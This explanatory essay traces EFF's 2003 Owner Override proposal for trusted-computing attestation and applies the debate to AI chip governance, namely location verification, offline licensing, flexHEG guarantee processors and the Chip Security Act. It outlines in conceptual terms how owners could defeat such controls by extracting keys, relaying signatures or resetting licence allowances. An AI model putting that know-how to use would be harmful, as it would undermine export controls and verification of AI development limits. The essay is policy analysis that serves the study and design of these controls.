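# Owner override in trusted computing, and why AI chip governance denies it to chip owners

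## What was Owner Override, and what was it meant to prevent?

In 2003 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, proposed Owner Override, a change to computer security hardware that would have let a computer's owner make the machine issue a false report about its own software. The proposal was aimed at trusted computing, a family of industry projects from about 2000 onwards that added hardware to personal computers so that they could protect secrets and prove to remote parties what software they were running. EFF accepted most of this hardware but objected that companies could use a machine's honest reports against its owner. The same question now arises for AI chips, the data-centre processors on which developers train and run artificial intelligence models. Many proposals for governing these chips depend on owners being unable to alter a chip's reports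 or limits, so that governments can check compliance with export controls or safety agreements. Whether EFF's objections apply to AI chips depends on what exactly EFF objected to.

Two projects dominated trusted computing in 2003. Microsoft was designing an operating system component first called Palladium and later the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. The Trusted Computing Group was writing the specification for a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, and some manufacturers had already begun to fit early versions. *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) described the group as an alliance of Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD.

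Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, made the case for the override in *Trusted Computing* in October 2003. He used Microsoft's division of the new hardware into four features. Memory curtaining isolates each program's memory so that not even the operating system can read it. Secure input and output protects what the user types and what the program displays from software that records keystrokes or the screen. Sealed storage derives encryption keys from the identity of the program and of the machine, so that a different program or computer cannot unlock the data. Remote attestation sends a distant party a statement of what software the machine is running, signed with a key held in hardware.

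Schoen thought all four were useful, and he spent some of the paper correcting other critics. He wrote that the specifications neither stopped a computer from running whatever software its owner liked nor required a mechanism for spying. Almost all of his criticism was about attestation.

### How attestation works

The hardware first computes a cryptographic hash of the machine's software. This short fingerprint changes if anyone alters the code. The chip stores these fingerprints in a set of registers. When a remote party, such as a bank's server, requests an attestation, it sends a random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The chip signs the register values together with that number, using a key that the manufacturer put inside the chip and that the owner never learns. The server then checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those it accepts, and either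 deals with the machine or refuses to.

A fingerprint only distinguishes one program from another, and the recipient must judge whether the program is good or bad. The owner can decline to give an attestation or switch the chip off, but under the Trusted Computing Group's design they cannot give an inaccurate attestation.

### The owner as adversary

A web browser's fingerprint changes whether a virus replaces part of the browser or the owner replaces it on purpose, and attestation exposes both changes in the same way. Schoen's main complaint was that the threat model, the account of which attackers a security design should stop, could therefore include the machine's owner. He thought this unusual in the history of computer security, and he noted that the vendors did not give it as one of their public reasons.

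Until then, a remote party could not know for certain what software a computer was running, and Schoen argued that this ignorance almost always helped owners. Some banks, for example, claimed to "require" Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another told it to identify itself as Microsoft's, which attestation would have prevented. Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar who followed the debate on a Stanford blog, pointed out that several browsers of the day offered this false identification as a feature. His *Owner Override IV* (2004) treated it as an owner override that already existed outside trusted computing.

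The harms Schoen expected were mostly commercial:

- **Lock-in.** A server could refuse every client program except its publisher's own. Schoen's example was Samba, free software that works with Microsoft's file servers because its developers had studied the protocol from outside. A server that demanded attestations could shut it out permanently.
- **Digital rights management (DRM).** A publisher could withhold a song or a document until the computer had proved that it was running a player that enforces the publisher's restrictions. Schoen called attestation the linchpin here, since without it the owner could substitute a less restrictive player before the file arrived.
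- **Forced upgrades and downgrades.** A service could turn away every version of a program but the one its operator preferred.
- **Remote revocation.** A program could fetch a list of banned documents from some authority and refuse to display them, even if they were already on the owner's disk. Schoen took this example from another critic, Lucky Green.

Schoen noted that none of these was part of Microsoft's design. Ordinary software could already attempt most of them, but owners could defeat it by modifying it or by running it in an emulator, a simulated computer that imitates a real one. Attestation would give the software's publisher reliable evidence of either trick.

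A year later, Schoen (2004) added an economic argument that doesn't depend on ill will. *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, submitted to the Trusted Computing Group, points out that somebody has to pay for deciding whether an unfamiliar configuration is safe. Before attestation, the makers of a minority system could make it compatible themselves, as Samba's developers had. With attestation, they would need the operator of each server to examine and approve their software, and the operator has the least reason to pay for that. This seems as serious a threat to minority systems as deliberate exclusion, and harder to forbid.

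### Why a right to refuse was not enough

Developers of trusted computing answered that attestation was voluntary. Schoen replied that this choice means little once important services require attestation, because an owner who refuses must go without the service. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, a column for *Linux Journal*, Schoen described the owner's options as telling the whole truth or giving "a highly suspicious 'No Comment'".

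Schoen (2003) put the point more carefully to Intel in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*. Intel was preparing its own trusted computing hardware and had promised that owners could opt in. Schoen argued that someone who never opts in can still end up worse off, because a service that is open to everyone today may exclude them once enough other people have opted in. He borrowed an analogy from the economist Thomas Schelling. A secret ballot protects voters from bribes and threats because they cannot prove how they voted. Computer owners had enjoyed the same protection without noticing it. Because they could not prove what software they ran, nobody could punish them for running the wrong software or for declining to disclose it.

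The analogy explains the odd form of the remedy. Silence does not protect an owner if the other side can treat it as an admission, so the remedy lets the owner falsify the answer. This makes the answer useless to anyone who wants to apply pressure.

### How the override would have worked

The idea first appeared in public in October 2002, a year before the paper. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), published after EFF had met the industry group, carried an early sketch from Schoen. The sketch relied on a "physical presence" indication already in the hardware designs, which lets the machine distinguish instructions given by physical action at the computer from those generated by software. The designers wanted this to stop malicious code from impersonating the user. Schoen saw no reason why the same signal should not also authorise the owner to override a policy.

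That sketch also covered sealed storage, which would have let owners read data locked against them. The 2003 version dealt only with attestation. An owner who is physically present and supplies the owner's credentials can have the chip sign register values the owner chooses instead of the real ones. The result looks like any other attestation. A virus cannot produce it because it cannot press a button or supply the credentials.

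Take a bank that wants to check a customer's browser, which somebody has altered.

| Who changed the browser | What the bank learns with no attestation | With attestation | With attestation and override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus | Nothing reliable; the altered browser can pose as the approved one | The fingerprint does not match, and the bank can refuse the connection | The fingerprint still does not match |
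| The owner | Nothing reliable; the owner can make the browser pose as the approved one | The fingerprint does not match, and the bank can refuse the connection | Whatever the owner chooses to report, including a match |

Plain attestation gives the bank the same result in both rows. Owner Override distinguishes the two cases, so a match now means either that nobody has changed the browser or that the owner has and doesn't want the bank to know. In Schoen's account, attestation would then reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge, but no others.

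The virus row needs a qualification, which Schoen himself supplied at the end of the year. In *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Schoen (2003) imagined an attacker who has tampered with a customer's browser so that it connects to the attacker's computer instead of the bank's. The bank asks for an attestation. The customer's chip accurately reports the tampering, but the attacker discards that report, uses the override on his own machine to produce a clean one, and passes it to the bank. The bank sees a valid signature from some chip and cannot tell that it is the wrong chip. To prevent this, the customer must have told the bank beforehand, by a separate route, which chip is theirs. Schoen thought the extra work was worth it for hardware that nobody could use against its owner. But the attack makes the claim in his October paper,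 that the override undermined none of the benefits claimed for the design, look a little too strong.

### What Schoen conceded

Owner Override would eliminate some uses of attestation. Schoen closed his paper with a table of the proposal's gains and losses. Among the losses, players could still cheat in network games by modifying their copy of the game, and projects that spread a calculation over thousands of volunteers' computers, such as SETI@home, could not be sure that the volunteers returned honest results or kept the data confidential. The table also lists the loss of "paternalist" policies that protect users from their own mistakes, and of any benefit owners might have drawn from robust DRM.

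In each of these cases, somebody wants to trust a computer but not its owner. Schoen put this at the centre of the dispute in his later comments to the Trusted Computing Group. He wrote that attestation separates trust in a device from trust in its owner, and that the override ties the two together again. He accepted losing this separation, reasoning that personal computers had never offered it and so the override took away nothing people already had.

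Owner Override would still have let employers use attestation to decide what software staff could run on the company network. An override requires the owner's credentials, and the employer owns the office computer. Employees would have had no override, a gap the writer Cory Doctorow later wrote about.

### Replies

Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a blog post sympathetic to the technology, replied within days. It compared the override to fixing cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them, and argued that if EFF wanted attestation to be worthless, it would be simpler to ask for its removal.

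Owner Override makes attestation worthless when the verifier suspects the owner, as Schoen intended, but attestation remains useful in other cases. In *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card* (2003), David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, separated attestation that convinces a machine's owner from attestation that convinces third parties, and observed that the override in effect converts the second kind into the first. An administrator checking whether an intruder has altered the company's servers needs only the first kind. The bank and its customer can also benefit, so long as both want to catch the virus.

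Unlimited Freedom had two better arguments. One was that sealed storage, which EFF was happy to keep, is the main cause of lock-in, because it lets a program encrypt its files so that no competitor can open them. In his paper, Schoen admitted only that sealed storage could make matters worse. Bechtold independently came to a similar view in *Owner Override*, noting that a provider could seal a shared secret inside its own client program and then deal only with clients that had the secret. An override confined to attestation would therefore have left part of the problem unsolved. The broader sketch of 2002 might have solved that part, as might Kursawe and Stüble's proposal in *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms* (2003) to give owners optional access to the chip's root storage key.

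The other argument was about what to compare attestation against. Schoen compared it with the existing world and assumed that the same services would be offered in both. Unlimited Freedom expected attestation to bring new services that nobody could yet afford to offer, and thought consumers could reject any with bad terms. Both sides were predicting a market that did not exist, and neither had much evidence.

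William Arbaugh, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doubted that attestation gave outsiders any control if owners decided when to use it. He pointed out that a server that checks a user's identity can also refuse a connection, and nobody calls that control over the user's computer. Arbaugh (2003), in *example*, added a case that should have troubled EFF's supporters, in which members of a file-sharing network want to keep out a modified client designed to identify them. Wagner (2003), in *example*, replied to the first point that checking identity leaves people free to choose their software, while checking software makes DRM and lock-in possible.

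Member companies of the Trusted Computing Group objected that Owner Override would make attestation less useful between businesses. One firm may wish to send another its trade secrets under a contract, with software that enforces the terms. If the recipient can override the attestation, the sender has less reason to trust the recipient's promise. On this view, an owner can benefit from being unable to falsify attestations, because others will then entrust it with more. In response, Schoen suggested designs in which only registered partners could verify a machine, or in which each verification took so much computation that nobody could demand attestations from the general public. He had not worked out a specific mechanism for limiting verification to registered partners.

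A legal alternative was to keep the hardware's attestations accurate and regulate how people used them. Under the rule Bechtold described, a service provider would always receive accurate attestations but could turn a customer away only for security reasons. AOL, for instance, could not have used them to exclude Yahoo's program from its messaging network if that program was equally secure. The settlement of the American antitrust case against Microsoft drew a similar distinction, allowing the company to withhold technical details of its security technology from rivals, but not merely to prevent competition. Bechtold liked this approach because it preserved the legitimate uses of attestation that the override would destroy. But he did not expect the United States to adopt such a rule soon, and he recognized that a company could easily present a commercial motive as a security reason, a danger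 the court in the Microsoft case had noted. He did not choose between the two remedies, but guessed that lawyers would favour regulation and technologists the override.

Kursawe and Stüble had meanwhile proposed a compromise between the two. The owner could substitute false values, but the chip would attach the true ones, encrypted so that only its manufacturer could read them. A bank customer could use any browser. If the customer later sued over a faulty transaction, the court could have the true values decrypted and see whether an unsupported browser was to blame. Bechtold (2004), in *Owner Override III*, found this interesting but doubted that checking afterwards would always be enough, since some providers need to know what a machine is running before they send it anything.

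The industry adopted none of this during the debate. By the end of 2003 Schoen had found no vendor with much interest in the override. Some vendors fairly objected that a fraudster might talk an owner into using it, and Schoen conceded that no design could give owners full control and also protect them from being deceived. In 2005 the Trusted Computing Group instead published non-binding principles. It said that coercing people into using the chip's functions was inappropriate but, according to Stanford CIS (2005), that preventing coercive and anticompetitive behaviour was "outside the scope of TCG".

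## Why would an AI chip control fail if the owner could override it?

Owner Override kept attestation useful against intruders but not against owners, and a chip smuggler is usually the owner. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers usually evade the rules by first importing chips legally into a third country. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, described the route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in, say, Malaysia imports the chips, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Until then, the company owns the chips, so it has whatever credentials an override would require and can pass them on with the hardware.

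*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that such figures are very uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

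International agreements raise the same difficulty. If two states agree to limit the training of AI models, the state or company that owns the chips is the party most able to break the limit. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, therefore uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around an on-chip control, including an otherwise respectable company evading a regulation.

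Chip governance requires being able to rely on a machine without trusting its owner, which Schoen was willing to give up. A regulator who trusted the owner could ask where the chips were and wouldn't need the chips to report their location.

### Location verification

The simplest proposed control estimates a chip's location by timing its replies. The regulator, or a company acting for it, runs "landmark" servers at known locations. As in remote attestation, a server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key held in its hardware. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

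Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who knows nothing about the cable can still limit the distance to 1,500 km. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 45 milliseconds to reply by fibre and at least 30 milliseconds over any connection.

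Real replies take longer than these minimums because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign. But delay can only make a chip look farther away. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that this includes delay an attacker adds on purpose. An owner in Beijing therefore could not make a chip look as if it were in Kuala Lumpur, although an owner in Kuala Lumpur could make one look as if it might be in China. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds, including signing time, to rule out a chip on the Chinese side.

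A late or missing reply can have an innocent cause, such as a congested network or a repair, so the check can't prove that a chip is in China. It can only prove that the chip is somewhere else, and when it fails to, the regulator has to treat that failure as grounds for investigation. Schoen had complained that an owner who declined to attest would look guilty, and location verification depends on this suspicion.

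A location check would fail if the owner could take the key out of the chip or authorise another machine to sign in its name, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip anywhere. Schoen's override, taken literally, would do little damage, because the owner's own chip would still do the signing and a chip in Beijing would still reply too late. A determined owner with physical access may be able to defeat the hardware that protects the key, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by their physical characteristics instead of by a stored key.

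The regulator also has to know where each chip should be, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining the timing checks with a central register of chips. IAPS judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap, though accounts of its cost estimates differ. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. Transformer reports 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Both figures are far below the $2.5 billion in smuggled chip sales that Dorsey mentions.

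In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers install themselves to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. The software could also indicate what country the chips are in, which would help an honest cloud company that has lost track of some equipment. It resembles the kind of attestation that David Wagner described in 2003, which convinces a machine's owner but not third parties. It provides weak evidence against a dishonest owner because a smuggler would not install it, and its absence is little evidence of smuggling because honest owners may also choose not to install it.

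### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chips have been illegally diverted, but only as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. These terms are from the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes.

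A second rule would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This includes cases with evidence of tampering or false signals. A mechanism that stops sending signals without explanation would therefore have to be reported, after a reasonable time for repairs.

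The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms under the bill. A legal attestation is a statement by a company and, unlike remote attestation, involves no signing hardware. It may deserve considerable trust if it comes from a large cloud provider with assets and a reputation to lose, but almost none if it comes from a shell company. Inspectors can see the chips directly, although Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. Of the three, only location trackers depend on chips that their owners cannot override.

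CSET's researchers would accept fewer methods. They assessed whether each of five categories, including video inspections and inventory software, was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise said only physical inspections and timed location signals currently met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signals did. Feldgoise still wanted inspections for following up leads, and said the signals had serious limitations.

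In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has designed computer chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

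This is one side's recollection of a private conversation, but other evidence supports it. Engineers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, and the independent experts Reuters consulted in 2025 agreed with Foster that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology needed. The association has a better case if "feasible" means secure against a hostile owner. A demonstration with a cooperative owner shows that a chip can reply to a server, but it doesn't rule out someone making the chip reply falsely.

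The House committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to the official action record reproduced in wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. By July it was one of three chip bills in an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Sen. Jim Banks's office. Negotiations were still under way in November. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills, apparently the same three. Bloomberg expected the final text within days.

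The committee's bill covers only verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. Foster's original 2025 plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

### Offline licensing

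Under offline licensing, a chip works at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence. Ansari summarises a scheme from RAND, an American research institute, and a more detailed circuit design by the engineer James Petrie.

1. The chip generates a random number. The owner sends it to the licensor, which could be the manufacturer or a government, along with the chip's identity.
2. The licensor decides whether the owner still qualifies. If so, it signs a licence for that chip, covering a fixed amount of use.
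3. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in its circuits, so nobody but the licensor can write a valid licence. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old one.
4. The chip deducts from the allowance as it computes. When the allowance runs out, RAND's version drops to 1% of normal performance, while Petrie's stops working.

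The scheme is called "offline" because the chip never has to connect to the licensor. Petrie would spread thousands of copies of the checking circuit across the chip, each controlling some essential function. Each copy needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would take up about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion.

This control fails if the owner can change the allowance or the public key, because resetting the allowance or replacing the key would let the chip run indefinitely. Neither change involves a false report, so the nearest precedent is Schoen's first sketch of 2002, in which owners could override a policy.

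Licensing gives the regulator a remedy that location checks lack. If chips go missing and the shell company has vanished, the licensor can refuse the next renewal without finding them. CNAS also had in mind owners who refuse to take part in a legally required check, since the licensor could deny them renewal too. The remedy is slow, though, because a diverted chip keeps working until its current licence runs out. Shorter licences would reduce this delay, but honest owners would then depend more on the licensor renewing on time.

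The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) reviewed the RAND and CNAS proposals and observed that they are conceptually very similar to DRM in design and enforcement. A licensor wants a chip to restrict how its owner uses computing capacity, much as a music publisher wants a player to restrict how its owner uses a song. A working override would therefore defeat licensing for the same reason Schoen expected it to defeat DRM. The comparison fits location checks less well, because in those the chip restricts nothing. Rohlf also warned that the controls protect nothing unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, because buyers can turn to chips without them.

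### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A chip's location and licence don't show what it is computing, which an agreement on AI development would need to cover. States are reluctant to limit themselves without assurance that their rivals are doing the same, and inspections thorough enough to provide that assurance could expose military and commercial secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware, called flexHEG, that would serve as a trusted third party.

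A flexHEG device puts the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, general-purpose "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can therefore record what the chip does, encrypt the results and sign statements about them. If someone interferes with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the device's secrets, including its signing key. The device can then no longer sign anything, so its owner cannot pass it off as intact. The circuit could optionally disable the AI chip permanently as well.

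Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and one of them secretly uses 20,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>22</sup>. No single chip comes near the limit, but together they perform 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twice the limit. The chips' guarantee processors would authenticate one another, add up their counts and sign a statement that the total was above or below the limit. The other state would learn neither the exact total nor anything about the model. But if the owner could make each chip report half its work, the run would appear to comply.

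A state might also want to prove that it has never used a given set of chips to train a model above the limit, which requires a complete record. Trusted computing let owners switch the security chip off. Even that option would invalidate the proof, because the state could have done the forbidden training while the processor was not recording.

The guarantee processor can also enforce a ruleset, for instance by stopping a training run that lacks certain safety features. Authority to update the ruleset could rest with anyone from the owner alone to a quorum of states. The device might require new firmware every three months or so and block the chip if the owner did not install it. An owner without authority over the ruleset must be unable to change the rules or avoid the updates.

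Petrie and colleagues expect owners to benefit from these restrictions, because a state that cannot falsify its own reports can make promises that its rivals will believe. Members of the Trusted Computing Group had made a similar argument about firms exchanging trade secrets. The argument seems stronger for states, because they have no common court where they can sue over a broken promise.

### Which designs are ready

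In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for technical readiness. A rating of "near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Version built on existing technology | Version with strong resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term | Requires R&D |
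| Signed licences | Near-term | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | None | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | None | Requires R&D |

Location checks and licences are both rated a grade lower when the design has to withstand a hostile owner, so the simpler versions mainly lack protection against an override. Physical inspection is possible now, but CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequately secure hardware, and Ansari allows another four years for enough of it to come into use.

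Ansari also argues for a less demanding standard than unbreakable hardware. International nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records that show when someone has interfered, and chips could be checked the same way. CNAS likewise thought that chips on which tampering leaves permanent evidence might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. By this standard, a control can still work if the owner can override it, as long as the regulator can find out. Owner Override would fail even this test, because Schoen designed its false reports to look exactly like true ones.

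## Does a public purpose make it legitimate to bind the owner?

EFF's 2003 case for owner override depended on three facts. The owners were mostly people with home computers, the parties demanding attestations were mostly companies protecting revenue, and a false report usually meant a lost sale. AI chips differ on all three. Their owners are mostly cloud companies, AI developers and governments, the rule can come from a legislature instead of a vendor, and the harm that regulators want to prevent falls on third parties.

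The possible harm is also much larger. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the examples of criminals or terrorists using advanced chips to prepare cyberattacks or design nerve agents. American lawmakers worry more about the Chinese military. These harms are less certain than a lost sale, though, and in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues described the risks that motivate their own proposal as speculative to various degrees.

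### The 2003 objections on data-centre chips

**Lock-in** becomes a much weaker objection. Schoen's examples required a server to learn what software a customer was running. A location check reveals nothing about software, so nobody can use it to shut out a competing program. The problem returns if a chip's permission to run depends on what it computes. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models and common simulations as safe, after which most chips that only run finished models would need no operating licence. The developer of an unusual model would still have to apply. Schoen had a similar fear in 2004, that the makers of minority systems would depend on somebody else to examine their software. A public authority has less reason than a competitor to refuse an application, though it may have little incentive to process it quickly.

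Private rule-making matters more because public law has so far not come first. On 30 November 2026, while Congress was still settling the defence bill, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company gave smuggling and diversion as its reasons, and Faisal adds that the software can track processors for US government audits. The purpose is public, but no legislature voted for the requirement. Nvidia announced it together with plans to apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access, so a customer who wants to challenge a condition must first find out whether Nvidia or the department imposed it.

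The argument from **personal autonomy** weakens most, because a company has no private life. Doctorow (2012), in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, based his human rights argument on devices such as hearing implants, where outside control of the software amounts to control of a person's senses. Outside control of a rack of AI chips does not give anyone that power over the rack's owner, although the rack may hold the private data of many people who do not own it.

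The objection about **consent under market pressure** becomes stronger with AI chips. Schoen argued that a right to refuse means little once important services require attestation, and buyers of AI chips have few alternatives. Democratic senators who opposed the sale of Nvidia's H20 to China in 2025 said that even this weaker chip, designed to comply with US export limits, gave China capabilities that its domestic chips could not. Unlimited Freedom argued in defence of trusted computing that customers could reject bad terms and buy elsewhere. A public mandate removes that defence, because Nvidia's main competitors are also American and the same law would bind them.

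**Hidden functions** also matter more, particularly when the buyer is a foreign state.

### Nvidia, China and the fear of a hidden switch

A secret function in a home computer might expose somebody's files, but in chips that a government relies on, it could give a foreign power leverage in a crisis. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let H20 sales to China resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. According to *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press report carried by CTV News, the regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, which they had included in the Chip Security Act that May.

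Neither point is evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that it did. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities still sent companies notices discouraging use of the chip, most strongly for government and national security work. China may also have wanted to help its own chipmakers, but a control that existed only in a stalled bill had already given it a reason to distrust the chip.

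In early August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that these would be a gift to hackers. He cited as a precedent the Clipper chip of 1993, a US National Security Agency encryption chip that gave the government access to its keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Reber did not object to monitoring software that customers knew about and consented to. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds fits this position poorly, because they will know about the software but Nvidia no longer lets them choose whether to accept it.

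Reber's argument works better against off-switches than against location checks. Someone who broke into a location-checking service could learn roughly where chips were, but could not turn them off. Even licensing does not require a remote stop command. Petrie and colleagues point out that owners control what information reaches a chip and could block such a command, so the only reliable off-switch is to withhold the next licence. An attacker would have to target the licensor, which is still the kind of single point of failure Reber warned about.

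The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied to Nvidia that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them, so a manufacturer could still add one. Foster's planned licensing bill would require something similar.

A foreign buyer also has to worry about who else might use a control. Doctorow cites Greece, where the law did not require telephone networks to have an interception function, but the equipment included one. In 2004 and 2005, an unknown intruder switched it on and collected private communications from the highest level of government.

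Public law also carries less authority abroad. Congress answers to American voters, and its rules are as external to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur as a vendor's are. Allies have objected too. Bernabei and colleagues quote a French government commission on AI that complained that President Biden's executive order on AI reinforced American dominance by slowing foreign development. They also expected that states building their own AI industries, such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, might be reluctant to join a US-led regime.

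One reply is that a country may attach conditions to goods it has no duty to sell. This seems right for conditions the buyer knows about when buying. It is less convincing for a rule that arrives in a firmware update after the buyer has built a data centre around the chips. The reply also assumes that the buyer's government can bargain. China could discourage use of the H20, although doing so hurt its own companies somewhat, but a smaller state might have no alternative chips.

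### Doctorow's argument against safety locks

The critics of trusted computing objected to more than commercial motives. In a talk in Berlin in late 2011, which he summarised the next year, Doctorow argued that well-founded safety demands would also produce computers that work against the people who hold them. He predicted that as more devices contained computers, regulators would ask for machines that run every program except a dangerous one. They might want self-driving cars that nobody can program to race, or biological 3D printers that cannot make harmful organisms.

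Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Doctorow argued that the closest approximation is a computer with a supervisory program that its owner cannot see or stop. Skilled attackers will break the restriction and share the method. Intruders who take over the supervisory program can act without the owner noticing. A government that relies on the restriction will be tempted to outlaw the disclosure of flaws in it. Doctorow did not dispute the aims. He was willing to accept that humans should not drive cars at all, but he still opposed letting only the state approve a car's software.

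The best reply starts from an exception Doctorow allowed. Aviation and nuclear regulators will want the final say over the software in airliners and reactors, and he conceded that this might not spread to the rest of life, because those industries already face unusually strict reporting rules and unannounced inspections. A large AI data centre is more like a reactor than a laptop, because it is expensive, conspicuous and run by one of a fairly small number of organisations. But governments do not yet inspect data centres as they inspect reactors, so this reply justifies locked chips only as part of a wider system of regulation that mostly doesn't exist.

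His technical objections also apply to some controls more than others. A location check does not involve telling good programs from bad ones. A flexHEG ruleset might, and on this point Petrie and colleagues partly agree with him. When someone uses a chip to search for weaknesses in a computer system, the chip cannot detect whether they mean to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Attackers can share their methods, but while one leaked secret can unlock a film for everyone, each AI chip has its own key. A smuggler would have to defeat the chips one at a time or find a flaw common to all of them, and states have the resources to look for one.

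### When binding the owner protects someone else

In his 2012 talk, Doctorow raised a difficulty for his own side. Even if owners won control of their computers, many people would still depend on machines owned by someone else, such as an employer's laptop or a rented car. He thought these users needed protection from owners but admitted that he had no general solution.

He did sketch one design, for an internet café. A customer who distrusts the café's computer restarts it with their own operating system. A small trusted program suspends and encrypts the café's system, and confirms to the customer that it is dormant. When the customer leaves, the program deletes their files, and the café gets its machine back intact. This works only if the café's owner cannot make the program give a false confirmation, and Schoen's override would let the owner do that.

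Confidential computing applies the same idea to cloud services, where the cloud company owns the machine and the customer owns the data:

1. The customer asks the processor for an attestation of the software that will handle the data.
2. The customer checks the signature and the software's fingerprint.
3. If both are acceptable, the customer sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the processor's protected area.
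4. The processor works on the data there and encrypts whatever leaves, so the cloud company's staff cannot read it.

If the cloud company could falsify the attestation, it could trick the customer into sending the key to software that copies everything. Binding the owner here protects the customer's privacy, the opposite of what Schoen feared.

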